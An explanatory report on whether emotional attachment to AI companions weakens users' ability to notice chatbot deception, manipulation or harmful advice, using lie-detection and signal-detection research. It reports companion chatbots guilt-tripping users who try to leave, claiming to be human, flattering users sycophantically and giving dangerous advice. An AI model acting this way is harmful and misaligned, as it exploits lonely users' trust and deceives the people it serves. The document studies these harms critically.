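# Emotional attachment to AI companions and users' capacity to notice misbehavior

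## Bonds with AI companions and what it means to notice misbehavior

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker built it for that. Some people use dedicated apps such as Replika or Character.AI, whose characters persist from one conversation to the next. Others use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Much of this use stays casual, but some of it grows into a bond that users describe as friendship or love. Nobody has settled whether such a bond makes a person worse at noticing when the chatbot deceives them, manipulates them or gives them bad advice.

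Whether attached users can notice a chatbot's misbehavior matters because much of their protection depends on them noticing it and acting on it. Companies provide buttons for reporting a bad reply. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Customers who dislike how a product treats them can cancel. If the most attached users are the least able to notice misbehavior, these safeguards protect them the least. If they notice it and stay anyway, warnings and labels are mostly the wrong remedy, because they provide information that users already have.

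Some researchers expect attachment to make users less watchful. Others think attached users stay alert, and a third view is that the chatbot's conduct matters more than users' feelings about it. Comparing these views requires specifying the kind of bond and what counts as noticing misbehavior.

### What kind of bond

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term "parasocial interaction" in 1956 to describe how audiences relate to performers on radio and television. A parasocial relationship is a lasting, one-sided bond with a media figure or character that feels mutual to the person who has it. Someone who has watched the same talk-show host for ten years may feel that they know the host and grieve when the show ends, even though the host doesn't know they exist.

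Attachment is a different and stricter concept. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed it to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and researchers later extended it to adult couples. *AI in Psychotherapy*, a review of chatbots in mental health care, summarizes Bowlby's 1969 definition as an emotional bond with four features. The person seeks to be near the other and is distressed by separation. They also feel safe in the other's presence and go to them for comfort when upset, which makes the other a "safe haven". Finally, the bond gives them the confidence to explore the world on their own, which makes the other a "secure base".

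The parasocial model fits chatbots badly because they respond to users. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarizes a May 2026 working paper in which Julian De Freitas, who studies consumer psychology at Harvard, draws a central contrast between celebrities and objects, which offer only a one-way relationship, and conversational AI, which gives personalized, empathetic feedback on demand with little risk of rejection. De Freitas therefore calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects."

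A talk-show host can mislead an audience, but a chatbot can tailor a lie to one lonely user because its replies depend on what that user types. Users can also check a chatbot for misbehavior by questioning it, which viewers can't do with a host. They can ask the same thing twice, catch a contradiction, and learn over months how the chatbot ordinarily behaves.

De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four markers of attachment. In one study of 14 Replika users, people made the chatbot part of their lunch breaks and bedtimes, sometimes for hours. In another, Replika users rated their relationship with the companion as closer than every human relationship except that with a family member, whereas users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. This evidence is suggestive, but the first study was small, and a rating of closeness is not itself one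 of the four markers. De Freitas also notes that companion characters talk as though they had feelings and needs, so users can come to feel responsible for looking after them, which has no counterpart in the infant model.

*Human-AI attachment*, a review of how people form intimate relationships with AI, describes some scholars who want the field to keep to the classic interpersonal definition of attachment. By that definition, a robust attachment exists only when a person seeks out the AI during emotional upset, shows significant distress on separation, and consistently gets a sense of safety or comfort from it. Fondness and heavy use would not qualify. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) use fifty years of research on human couples and friends to examine whether people's relationships with chatbots are close relationships at all.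 They found some of the characteristic features: human and chatbot can influence each other, they talk often and about many things over time, and users perceive the replies as supportive. These features still fall well short of attachment in Bowlby's sense.

A third option is to treat these bonds as a construct of their own instead of fitting them into an existing one. The preprint *What is Digital Attachment?* criticizes the debate for swinging between calling them addictions and romanticizing them as harmless. It proposes the term "digital attachment" for a sustained, emotionally invested bond with something responsive or perceived as responsive.

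Much of this dispute is about measurement, and the existing measures are inconsistent. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review of research on problematic AI use, found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI. Only three measured it as attachment. The other five used frameworks from addiction research, even though the phenomena they studied were attachment-like. Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed a newer measure, the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, across five studies with 1,259 participants. According to the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, it distinguishes emotional closeness, the substitution of AI for human contact, and a respectful or moral regard for the AI. Felt comfort is close to Bowlby's safe haven, but none of the three components corresponds neatly to separation distress or a secure base, so a high score may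 not indicate attachment in the strict sense.

This report follows Bowlby closely in defining attachment as a bond in which a person seeks closeness, comfort and security from another and is distressed by separation. Each study needs to be checked for whether it shows attachment in this sense or only liking or habit. The distinction matters because the features of attachment could have different effects on how users judge a chatbot's behavior. Someone who comes to a chatbot for comfort when upset is probably not reading its replies critically. Someone who would suffer from losing it has a reason to excuse the misbehavior they do notice. A secure base, if chatbots can provide one, might help, because people who feel secure can find fault more easily.

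### How many people

Estimates of how many people have such bonds vary several-fold, mainly because survey researchers count different things.

The broadest recent figure for American adults comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. It found that 27% of adult internet users had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months. That group includes people who talk to a chatbot to amuse themselves, which 66% of the group had done. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of all adult internet users. YouGov surveyed 1,000 adult internet users in May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points (Rainie and Husser, 2026).

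Some questions in the same survey come close to the markers of attachment. About half of these companion users (51%) said that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset, which roughly matches the safe-haven marker. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit, and 36% not at all. 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% chose "it's more complicated than that". So perhaps one adult internet user in twelve has an AI they call a friend, and fewer expect to miss it a lot. Most of the group did not become companion users through a companion app; 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months, and 8% had used Character.AI.

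The widest survey of young people is Gallup's, with more than 16,000 respondents aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% of them had used AI as a companion. Their ratings of these relationships varied greatly by country. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and "medium" was the most common rating in most countries.

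Narrower survey questions produce lower figures. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) cites a Pew finding that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and a Rithm Project survey in which the figure for personal and relational support was 18%.

One survey shows how far the wording can move the result. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, questioned about 5,500 American students. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), the finding is that nearly two-thirds use AI both for schoolwork and as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Yet when the Jed Foundation previewed the data in July 2026, it said that nearly a third use AI for advice on relationships or problems and a little more than one in ten for companionship. The larger figure bundles companionship with any use under stress.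 One 15-year-old told NPR about repeatedly asking ChatGPT, before a chemistry test, whether everything would be OK. That counts as turning to AI in distress, and it's a long way from an attachment. (The two accounts also differ on how many students use AI at all, 90% against four in five, which bundling does not explain.)

Teenagers don't seem to be very fond of chatbots in general, either. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that, in a national census of media use, 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoy it a lot, and 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without.

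Self-reports may understate users' involvement, though. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites 2025 work by Zhang in which 92.9% of students showed companionship-style behavior in their chat logs, while 11.8% acknowledged using AI for companionship. The first number depends on how broadly one defines "companionship-style". Even so, the gap suggests that people don't reliably report their own involvement, and that a study that sorts users into attached and unattached by asking them will put some in the wrong group.

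Attached users may also differ from others before any bond forms. Young people who use AI as a friend report more loneliness in the Gallup data, and students who turn to AI in distress report worse mental health in JED's. Neither survey shows whether these problems came before the AI use. If researchers find that attached users miss more manipulation than others, they will have to ask whether loneliness or depression explains the difference.

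### Misbehavior, and what a user can do about it

Misbehavior here means deception, manipulation or harmful advice by the AI system, whether intended or accidental. A model that agrees with a user's bad plan because training rewarded agreeable answers misbehaves as much as one that a company has tuned to keep people paying.

An AI companion deceives a user when it leads them to believe something false, for example by answering yes when they sincerely ask whether a real person is typing.

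Manipulation means steering a person by bypassing or exploiting their judgment, usually toward an aim they haven't been told about. Neuroscience News describes a message that Character.AI displayed to people deleting their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love we shared". The user wants to leave, while the company benefits if they stay, and the message appeals to grief instead of giving a reason. Companions also make such appeals during conversations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotionally manipulative tactics when users signaled that they were about to leave, such as making them feel guilty or suggesting that they were not free to go.

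*Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, an article from the California School Boards Association (CSBA), describes a risk review by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. In the review, AI companions gave testers advice that could kill someone who followed it, and one supplied a recipe for napalm.

These examples differ in how easily a user can notice the misbehavior. The napalm recipe is obvious from the text itself. Users can't detect the lie about being human without outside knowledge. Manipulation when a user tries to leave is often visible only as a pattern, because a single "don't go yet" looks like affection. It takes twenty of them, each arriving exactly when the user tries to log off, to look like a retention device. Long-time users have seen these repeated messages, but they may not recognize them as manipulation.

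Safeguards that depend on users require them to notice misbehavior, judge it wrong, resist it, and then leave or report it, and a person can stop after any of these steps. For example, someone might say goodnight to a companion and read that it will be lonely without them. Noticing means recognizing that the reply pressures them to stay. They may still not judge it wrong, since one person finds sweet what another finds creepy. Resisting means closing the app anyway. Leaving means giving up the product, and reporting means telling the company or a regulator what it does.

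Attachment could interfere at each step for a different reason. One respondent in the Elon survey called AI "my only real buddy that won't betray me", and someone who believes that has little reason to look for betrayal. Another wrote that AI does not care about them but is "good at making me feel like it does". This person clearly recognizes the illusion and still describes a relationship. Separation distress is most relevant to the last step, because leaving is what causes it. If De Freitas is right that users feel responsible for their companions, reporting one might also feel like turning in a friend.

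In the Elon survey, some people noticed misbehavior and kept using AI. Among companion users, 35% said that their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much, 27% that it sometimes wants to keep them talking, and 6% that it sometimes discourages them from talking with other people. All of these respondents had used AI for personal purposes within the past six months, so anything they noticed before then had not made them quit. (The sample excludes anyone who noticed and quit earlier, so it can't show how common that is.) Also, 20% of companion users had asked an AI whether their own use of AI was healthy or dependent. That shows some watchfulness, though it relies on the judgment of the kind of system they were asking about.

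Researchers often measure compliance, which means doing what the system recommends, whether or not one has noticed anything wrong. Compliance is easy to record and easy to mistake for a failure to notice. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of the literature on dependence on conversational AI, distinguishes trust, reliance, and attachment. Trust is an expectation about the system. Reliance is a decision to delegate a task or judgment to it, and over-reliance is delegating without adequate scrutiny. Attachment concerns closeness and felt support. A person can be high on one of these and low on another, so evidence that attached users comply more does not by itself show that they notice less.

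### Telling apart and speaking up

Counting how often people miss misbehavior does not show why they miss it. Suppose researchers show someone a mix of manipulative and innocent messages from a companion and ask them to flag the manipulative ones. A person who flags few messages may be unable to tell the two kinds apart, or may tell them apart quite well but want a lot of evidence before accusing anyone. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well a person distinguishes the messages (sensitivity) from how readily they flag them (response bias).

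In the model, every message arouses some amount of suspicion. The amounts for innocent messages form a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of one. The amounts for manipulative messages form a curve of the same width, shifted upward by a distance called d′ ("d-prime"). The user flags any message that arouses more suspicion than a cut-off, k. Researchers can observe the hit rate (the share of manipulative messages the user flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of innocent messages the user flags). The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

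In this model z(hits) equals d′ − k, and z(false alarms) equals −k. Subtracting one from the other makes the cut-off disappear and leaves the sensitivity:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Response bias, written c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves up to the cut-off, or k − d′/2. In terms of the observable rates:

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A d′ of zero means the person is guessing. A positive c means they are reluctant to flag anything, and a negative c means they are quick to flag things. c also captures truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest more often than they are.

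Here are three invented users. The last three columns suppose that each of them reads 200 messages, of which 20 are manipulative.

| User | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Caught | Missed | Innocent but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 | 14 | 6 | 36 |
| B | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| C | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 8 | 12 | 36 |

A represents a person before they bond with a chatbot, and B and C represent two ways that person might turn out afterwards. B and C miss the same number of manipulative messages, so the damage would look the same in an experiment that counted only misses. But B can still tell manipulative messages from innocent ones as well as A can, and has only become less willing to flag messages. About half of B's flags are correct (8 of 17). Only C's judgment has got worse, because C flags innocent messages as often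 as A does but catches far fewer manipulative ones, and just 8 of C's 44 flags are correct.

B makes half as many mistakes as A, 21 against 42. Whether B is better off depends on how much harm a miss does. A user who falls for one guilt trip at bedtime loses a few minutes of sleep, but one who falls for advice to stop taking a medicine could be harmed far more. In that case, preventing one miss would be worth nine false alarms.

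The two kinds of decline also call for different help. A reminder to be suspicious might help B, who can still distinguish misbehavior from normal behavior but has a high threshold for calling it misbehavior. The same reminder would mostly lead C to make more false accusations. C needs better evidence, such as examples of the tactic, or a system that does not use it.

The value of c can change even when the cut-off does not. A and C have the same false-alarm rate and therefore the same cut-off (k = 0.84), so C's higher c does not show growing reluctance. It is higher because the curves are closer together, which moves the midpoint. It is safer to look at both raw rates alongside d′ and c. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so researchers need many messages per person or a standard correction.

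A harder problem is that flagging combines the first two of the four steps. Someone who notices that the goodnight message makes them want to stay, and likes it, will not flag it. In the data, that person looks like B, or like C if they tolerate only the messages that work on them. Asking users separately whether a message is meant to keep them there and whether that is all right would partly fix this.

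Surveys cannot measure any of these quantities. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, a separate Elon poll from May 2026 (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 22% of American users of language models said they had felt manipulated. The poll did not record what made them feel that way. The figure would rise if chatbots became more manipulative or if users became more wary, and it does not show how many of the remaining 78% had met no manipulation and how many had missed it. The companion survey has the same limit. It also reports closeness and complaints as separate totals, so readers cannot tell whether the 31% who call their chatbot a friend are the same users who say it agrees too much.

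A study of whether attachment changes users' ability to notice misbehavior has to measure the bond, then show people a mix of messages known to be either misbehavior or innocent. It would also help to test the same people before and after the bond forms. Because that takes weeks, a month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI suits this purpose better than a single hour in a laboratory.

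## The view that attachment lowers people's guard

Psychologists and communication researchers developed most of the case for this view before chatbots could hold a conversation, by studying how well dating couples, spouses and friends catch each other's lies. Several concluded that closeness can make people worse at catching lies, even though someone who has lived with a partner for years knows how the partner normally talks.

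### Closeness, confidence and belief

In 1986 Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks proposed that people become less accurate at telling each other's lies from truths as they grow closer. They argued that closeness makes each person more confident of being able to read the other. This confidence strengthens each person's truth bias, a term McCornack and Parks coined for the presumption that someone is honest, so each misses more of the other's lies.

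The first step is a problem only if confidence grows faster than accuracy. Swann and Gill, who studied dating couples, explain how that can happen. A person who learns that their partner gives to charity and goes to church may become more confident that the partner has had few previous lovers, because all three seem to reflect the same moral character. Their picture of the partner is richer, but their guess is no more accurate. Users of AI companions learn such details too. They may know that the companion remembers their dog's name and never loses patience, but neither fact bears on whether its advice about a medicine is right.

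People who trust their ability to read others take the second step easily, because if they are sure they would notice a lie, not noticing one seems like evidence that there was none.

Levine and McCornack tested the later steps on romantic couples in 1992. *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* (Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues, 2016) summarizes their finding that people who were more confident of reading their partner had a stronger truth bias and were less accurate at detecting deception. This is direct evidence about detection but less direct evidence about attachment, because people can also feel confident of reading someone they have no bond with, such as a stranger at a poker table.

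Morris and colleagues then ran their own study, and its main result goes against McCornack and Parks. They recruited 45 pairs of same-sex students who had been friends for about a month. They filmed one friend from each pair watching funny and sad film clips, having told them to show their real reaction to half of the clips and fake the opposite reaction to the rest. The other friend watched this footage and footage of a stranger, and guessed which reactions were fake. Across the whole study, these judges were right 61% of the time about their friends and 48% about strangers, where chance would give 50%.

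The researchers repeated the test five months later. Among the 25 pairs who felt close at both sessions, accuracy about the friend rose from 56% to 66%. Among the other pairs it did not change reliably. (The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, as it was only marginally significant. The close friends' advantage in judging each other over strangers grew from 6 points to 28, but more than half of that growth came from their getting worse at judging strangers.)

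At the second session the judges also rewatched the films from the first session, and the close friends again scored 56% on them. So their friends had become easier for them to read, rather than they themselves becoming better judges.

Other results also conflict with a simple decline. In the dissertation *Examinations of the Deception Attribution Process of Friends and Intimates*, Comadena found that intimate partners were generally better than friends at detecting deception about both facts and emotions. The review *Accuracy and Bias of Judgments in Romantic Relationships* concludes that partners usually judge each other too favorably but still track each other well. For example, they might overrate a partner's kindness in general but still notice the weeks when the partner is less kind. This resembles the hypothetical user B in the previous section, whose response bias changed while their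 sensitivity stayed the same.

An experiment in *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information* tested how closeness affects belief by keeping the message the same and changing only its supposed source. Participants read what someone had reported as the outcome of a roll and learned that this person was either a close friend or a stranger. They believed low numbers about 90% of the time from either source, but they doubted high numbers, the kind a cheat would report, more when they came from a stranger. Participants had little to go on besides the number and the label, so the experiment measures willingness to believe rather than skill at detecting lies. People would be right to believe friends more if friends cheat each other less often than strangers do.

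### When trusting pays

Truth-default theory generalizes that defense of trust. Levine (2021) explains in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that people normally believe what they are told without even considering that it might be a lie, unless something triggers suspicion, such as a contradiction or an experimenter asking whether the speaker is lying. Levine's favorite example is from psychology laboratories, where researchers often have an assistant pose as another participant. The real participants almost never suspect this, so their accuracy in detecting the deception is near zero.

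People do somewhat better when researchers ask them outright whether a statement is true. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo of more than 200 studies, in which people without special training correctly judged 54% of statements, including 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

Because people do better on truths than on lies, their overall accuracy depends on how many lies they meet. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, describes a formula for this, which he developed with Hee Sun Park:

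accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

Suppose a trusting person judges 80% of truths and 30% of lies correctly. In a typical experiment, half of the messages are lies, so this person's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 55%. If only 5% of messages are lies, their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 77.5%. The table compares this person with two other hypothetical people.

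| Person | Right about truths | Right about lies | Accuracy if half are lies | Accuracy if 5% are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 80% | 30% | 55% | 77.5% |
| Suspicious | 60% | 50% | 55% | 59.5% |
| Believes everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 95% |

The trusting person and the suspicious person score the same in the experiment, where half the statements are lies, but the trusting person scores much higher when lies are rare. Out of 200 statements containing 10 lies, the suspicious person catches five lies and wrongly doubts 76 honest statements, while the trusting person catches three and wrongly doubts 38. A person who believes everything scores highest but never catches a lie, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well someone can protect themselves.

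The formula holds in live conversation. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied the share of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. In each experiment, accuracy changed linearly with the share of lies, whether the people already knew each other or were strangers.

Levine claims that trust is beneficial only if most communication is honest and being deceived does little harm. An AI companion probably meets the first condition over an ordinary day, since most of the conversation is harmless chat. But misbehavior may be concentrated at certain moments, as with the manipulative farewells described in the previous section. The relevant rate for someone saying goodnight is the share of replies to goodbyes that are manipulative, which could be far above 5%. The user's level of trust at that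 moment comes from months of chat in which trusting was fine. The second condition fails whenever the bad reply concerns medicine or self-harm.

According to truth-default theory, people catch almost no lies from strangers unless something makes them suspicious. If so, attachment can't lower that rate much further. It would have to make people less likely to become suspicious, for instance by making a contradiction seem like a quirk, or change what they do with a suspicion once they have it. An experiment that asks participants to look out for manipulation makes them suspicious from the start, so it could miss the first effect entirely.

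Truth bias can also weaken. In a 1990 study of 107 unmarried couples, McCornack and Levine found that, under certain conditions, making people suspicious substantially improved their accuracy at detecting a partner's deception. Levine has since reinterpreted such results, concluding that suspicion makes people better at judging lies but worse at judging truths, and that the gains and losses roughly cancel when averaged. Warning attached users would probably bring the same trade-off.

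### Reasons not to notice

McCornack and Parks describe a kind of overconfidence. A different explanation is that people sometimes fail to notice things about a partner because noticing would hurt.

Empathic accuracy is how well someone infers what another person is thinking and feeling. In 1995 Simpson, Ickes and Blackstone studied it in dating couples who had to evaluate attractive potential dates in front of each other. They argued that partners misread each other when an accurate reading would threaten the relationship, which researchers now call motivated inaccuracy. In Ickes and Simpson's later model, as Morris and colleagues summarize it, people are most prone to motivated inaccuracy when their partner's thoughts threaten them or the relationship and the partner's words and behavior are ambiguous enough to allow a kinder reading.

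This kind of ignorance can protect a relationship. According to *Love Lost in Translation*, couples become less intimate and less stable when one partner reads the other's attention to an attractive alternative more accurately.

The best support from lie-detection research is a 1999 study by Anderson, described by Morris and colleagues, because it measured detection among people with a real bond. People judged whether their romantic partner, and a stranger, were being honest about finding someone else attractive. Romantic partners were less accurate judges than strangers and had a stronger truth bias, particularly on the lie that mattered most to them, when their partner pretended not to be attracted to the other person.

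Morris and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern in their own study of friends. Judges read friends' emotions better than strangers' when the emotions were genuine, but not when they were faked. The advantage shrank most when a friend was hiding an unpleasant emotion. An earlier study by Sternglanz and DePaulo found that close friends were worse than less close friends at reading hidden unpleasant emotions, even though the emotions had nothing to do with the friendship. People may be respecting a friend's privacy, which would mean that even a weak motive can make them less accurate.

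Later evidence is mixed. *Empathic Accuracy in Clinical Populations* describes a study by Miano and colleagues in which 34 couples without a psychiatric diagnosis read each other less accurately during a conversation that threatened the relationship. Women with borderline personality disorder became more accurate in the same situation, and some studies have found that anxiously attached people do as well. *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication* notes that recent studies did not fully confirm the theory. Motivated inaccuracy therefore seems to occur in some couples and under some threats, but the evidence does not justify expecting it of everyone who is attached.

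Couples may also have little to gain from being accurate about each other's honesty. Le et al. (2025), in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, had 214 couples discuss a change that one partner wanted. People who perceived more honesty reported greater well-being and relationship satisfaction, but the accuracy of their perceptions did not predict either. If believing that a partner is honest brings these benefits, contented couples have little reason to check whether the belief is true.

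Many of the lies are also ones people would rather believe. Morris and colleagues cite diary research by DePaulo and Kashy in which 44% of the lies told to friends were altruistic, meant to spare the friend's feelings or make them feel good. Another 19% were meant to avoid conflict and keep the friendship going. A sycophantic chatbot's praise for a weak business plan is a similar falsehood, and the user has much the same reason to accept it.

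Another reason comes from parasocial research and concerns persuasion more than lying. In 2008 the communication scholar Emily Moyer-Gusé proposed a theory of why entertainment can persuade people who would resist a lecture. According to the theory, viewers who feel they know a character may be less likely to feel that someone is trying to persuade them. They may then do less counterarguing, or silently thinking up objections. Users could likewise raise fewer objections when a companion recommends a product during an affectionate conversation. Still, a viewer can recognize product placement and not bother to argue with it, so less counterarguing does not prove that someone has failed to notice the persuasion.

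### From couples to chatbots

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), who are psychiatrists, neuroscientists and AI researchers, apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *Technological folie à deux*. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion. The researchers argue that people who form trusting, emotionally dependent relationships with chatbots may struggle to tell which replies deserve skepticism, especially if they have mental health problems or insecure attachment styles.

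They argue in part that habits from human conversation mislead people. A friend's certainty usually helps the listener judge how far to believe them, but a chatbot can sound certain whether or not it is right. Users also tend to underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop in which the user expresses a belief, the chatbot affirms it, the belief grows stronger, and the user's next messages push the chatbot further in the same direction. One belief that can grow this way is that the chatbot is a companion who understands the user.

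The evidence for the loop is thin so far. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other, which shows that the model adapts to a paranoid user in an unhelpful way. No people took part, so the simulation didn't measure human attachment or people's ability to detect misbehavior. For human users, Dohnány and colleagues rely on anecdotal reports of mental health crises and on surveys taken at a single time. In one survey, the heaviest users of ChatGPT were more likely to see it as a friend and had worse psychological and social outcomes, but nobody tested whether those users missed any misbehavior.

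They acknowledge that direct evidence that anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to chatbots, makes people more susceptible to having their beliefs changed "is limited". One study they cite, a preregistered study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, does not clearly support the link. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), participants who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more emotion were slightly less likely to. Attributing consciousness to it showed no positive association with taking its advice.

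The study measured compliance and people's beliefs about ChatGPT, not their attachment to it. A person can love a companion without believing that it has feelings. Even so, the results suggest that whether people obey a chatbot depends more on how knowledgeable it seems than on how much it seems to care about them.

Freire and colleagues make a weaker and more defensible claim than Dohnány and colleagues. They suggest that emotional dependence may magnify the consequences of an unsafe reply, because advice from a trusted confidant affects people more than the same words from an impersonal tool. This could be true even if attached users notice just as much as others. Suppose a chatbot tells two people that their family would be better off without them, and both recognize that this is a terrible thing for a chatbot to say. The one who has confided in it every night for a year may still be hurt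 far more. Freire and colleagues base their claim partly on an analysis of 35,390 Replika conversation excerpts shared publicly by users. The excerpts include harmful replies but can't show how common such replies are or what they caused, so even this weaker claim remains a plausible inference.

If the weaker claim is right, training attached users to spot bad replies would help them less than reducing the number of bad replies.

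In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest further routes to harm as hypotheses for others to test. One trait they discuss is a companion's tendency to make users feel protective of it. They reproduce a post by a Replika user who had stopped talking to the companion for a day while worrying about how it would manage if the user were ever unable to return. Someone who feels this way has a motive to excuse the companion, which is close to what Ickes and Simpson described.

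If McCornack and Parks's overconfidence explanation is right, an attached user should become more likely to believe everything a chatbot companion says, even about the boiling point of an acid. If motivated inaccuracy is the cause, the user should still judge claims about chemistry well but misjudge whatever threatens the bond. With a companion, the threatening fact is often that its affection serves a company's interest in keeping the user there. A pleading reply to a goodbye points to that fact, but it is ambiguous because it can also pass for fondness. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving attached users both kinds of falsehood, but an experiment that used only trivia questions would miss the effect of motivated inaccuracy.

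### Nervous cues and mutual friends

A chatbot doesn't blush, hesitate or look away when it lies, as a human partner may, but this difference weakens the analogy between them only slightly. Levine reports that cues such as averted eyes and fidgeting have almost no diagnostic value across speakers, and attributes the slightly better than chance results in lie-detection experiments to a small number of very bad liars who give themselves away. Chatbots never give themselves away like this, so their users lose only a small advantage.

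Users of AI companions have less of the advantage that friends have over strangers in detecting lies. In the study by Morris and colleagues, close friends improved because the person in the film became easier to read, not because the judge got better. A chatbot's text gives users no face to become familiar with, and nothing suggests that a model's false statements become easier for a particular user to recognize over time. Personalization might make them harder to recognize if the model learns what that user will accept. The best evidence that closeness helps people catch lies therefore applies poorly to chatbots, while the mechanisms that make people overconfident or unwilling to look for lies apply fairly well.

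One advantage of written conversation is that chatbot users can often reread old conversations and look up claims as they read them, which is harder to do when talking in person. Levine argues that people detect lies much better than experiments suggest when they can check facts, judge plausibility and consider motives.

Asking the chatbot itself is less useful than it seems. Levine describes a "probing effect" in which people who hear a speaker being questioned believe the speaker more, without judging the speaker's honesty more accurately. Strategic questions, which draw out checkable information, do help. A user who asks a companion "do you really mean that?" and gets a warm yes may feel reassured without being better informed. Dohnány and colleagues also point out that chatbots tend to reverse their position too readily when challenged. A retraction therefore does not show that the first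 answer was wrong.

The lack of a shared social circle is probably the more serious difference. Levine notes that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies afterwards, through evidence or a confession. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, point out that people can also question informants and look into someone's motives. A woman who suspects her boyfriend of lying about his weekend can ask his friends. No one else witnesses a user's conversations with an AI companion, and it has no friends or relatives who have seen how it behaves with other people. Replika users do discuss their companions on Reddit, where someone might learn that everybody received the same touching message, but they have to look for that information, and an attached user may not want to find it.

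Those who use chatbots for companionship also tend to have fewer people they can ask about a chatbot's behavior. Freire and colleagues cite a study of 1,131 Character.AI users in which people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using the service. Knox and colleagues raise the possibility that a companion that acts jealous could shrink that network further. A study could therefore find that attached users miss more misbehavior even if attachment had not affected their judgment, because they had fewer people to show the conversation to.

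## The view that attached users stay alert

People attached to a chatbot may catch its misbehavior as well as other users do, though no experiment has shown this. The reasons to expect it come from research on how people judge what they hear and from the behavior of users, who often describe their companions realistically and protest loudly when a company changes them.

### Open vigilance

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organization CNRS, argues that people are much harder to fool than scholars have usually thought. He reasons that if listeners lost more than they gained by listening, they would have evolved to ignore what others told them, much as chimpanzees ignore a person who points something out to them. Humans depend on communication for almost everything, so he concludes that they must be fairly good at sorting useful messages from harmful ones. Mercier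 calls the mental mechanisms that do this "open vigilance", because people can safely be open to others only if they check what others say.

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Mercier says that people first compare a claim with what they already believe, and by default they set it aside if it clashes. A good argument or trust in the speaker can overcome this resistance. Trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and whether they have a reason to hide it. For example, people don't believe a brother who tells them to fold at poker, but they usually believe him away from the table, because misleading them would put the relationship at risk. So trust in a friend is a judgment about the friend's interests, and people can withdraw it when those interests change.

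If Mercier is right, attachment should leave much of a user's vigilance intact. A user who knows that a medicine is dangerous still knows it after becoming attached to a companion. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites evidence that the first step, comparing a claim with what one already knows, is automatic. Readers slow down at claims that contradict their knowledge, even when instructed to ignore the contradiction. Mercier adds that tired or distracted people tend to stop changing their minds, which would protect someone who uses the app while exhausted.

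Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that scholars have exaggerated gullibility, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful. AI companions give more specific reasons for doubt, some of which follow from Mercier's own account. Sycophantic replies easily pass the first check because they repeat what the user already thinks. The speaker's interests are also harder to judge. A friend who lies can lose the friendship, but a chatbot has nothing comparable to lose, and the company behind it loses a subscriber only if the subscriber notices the deception.

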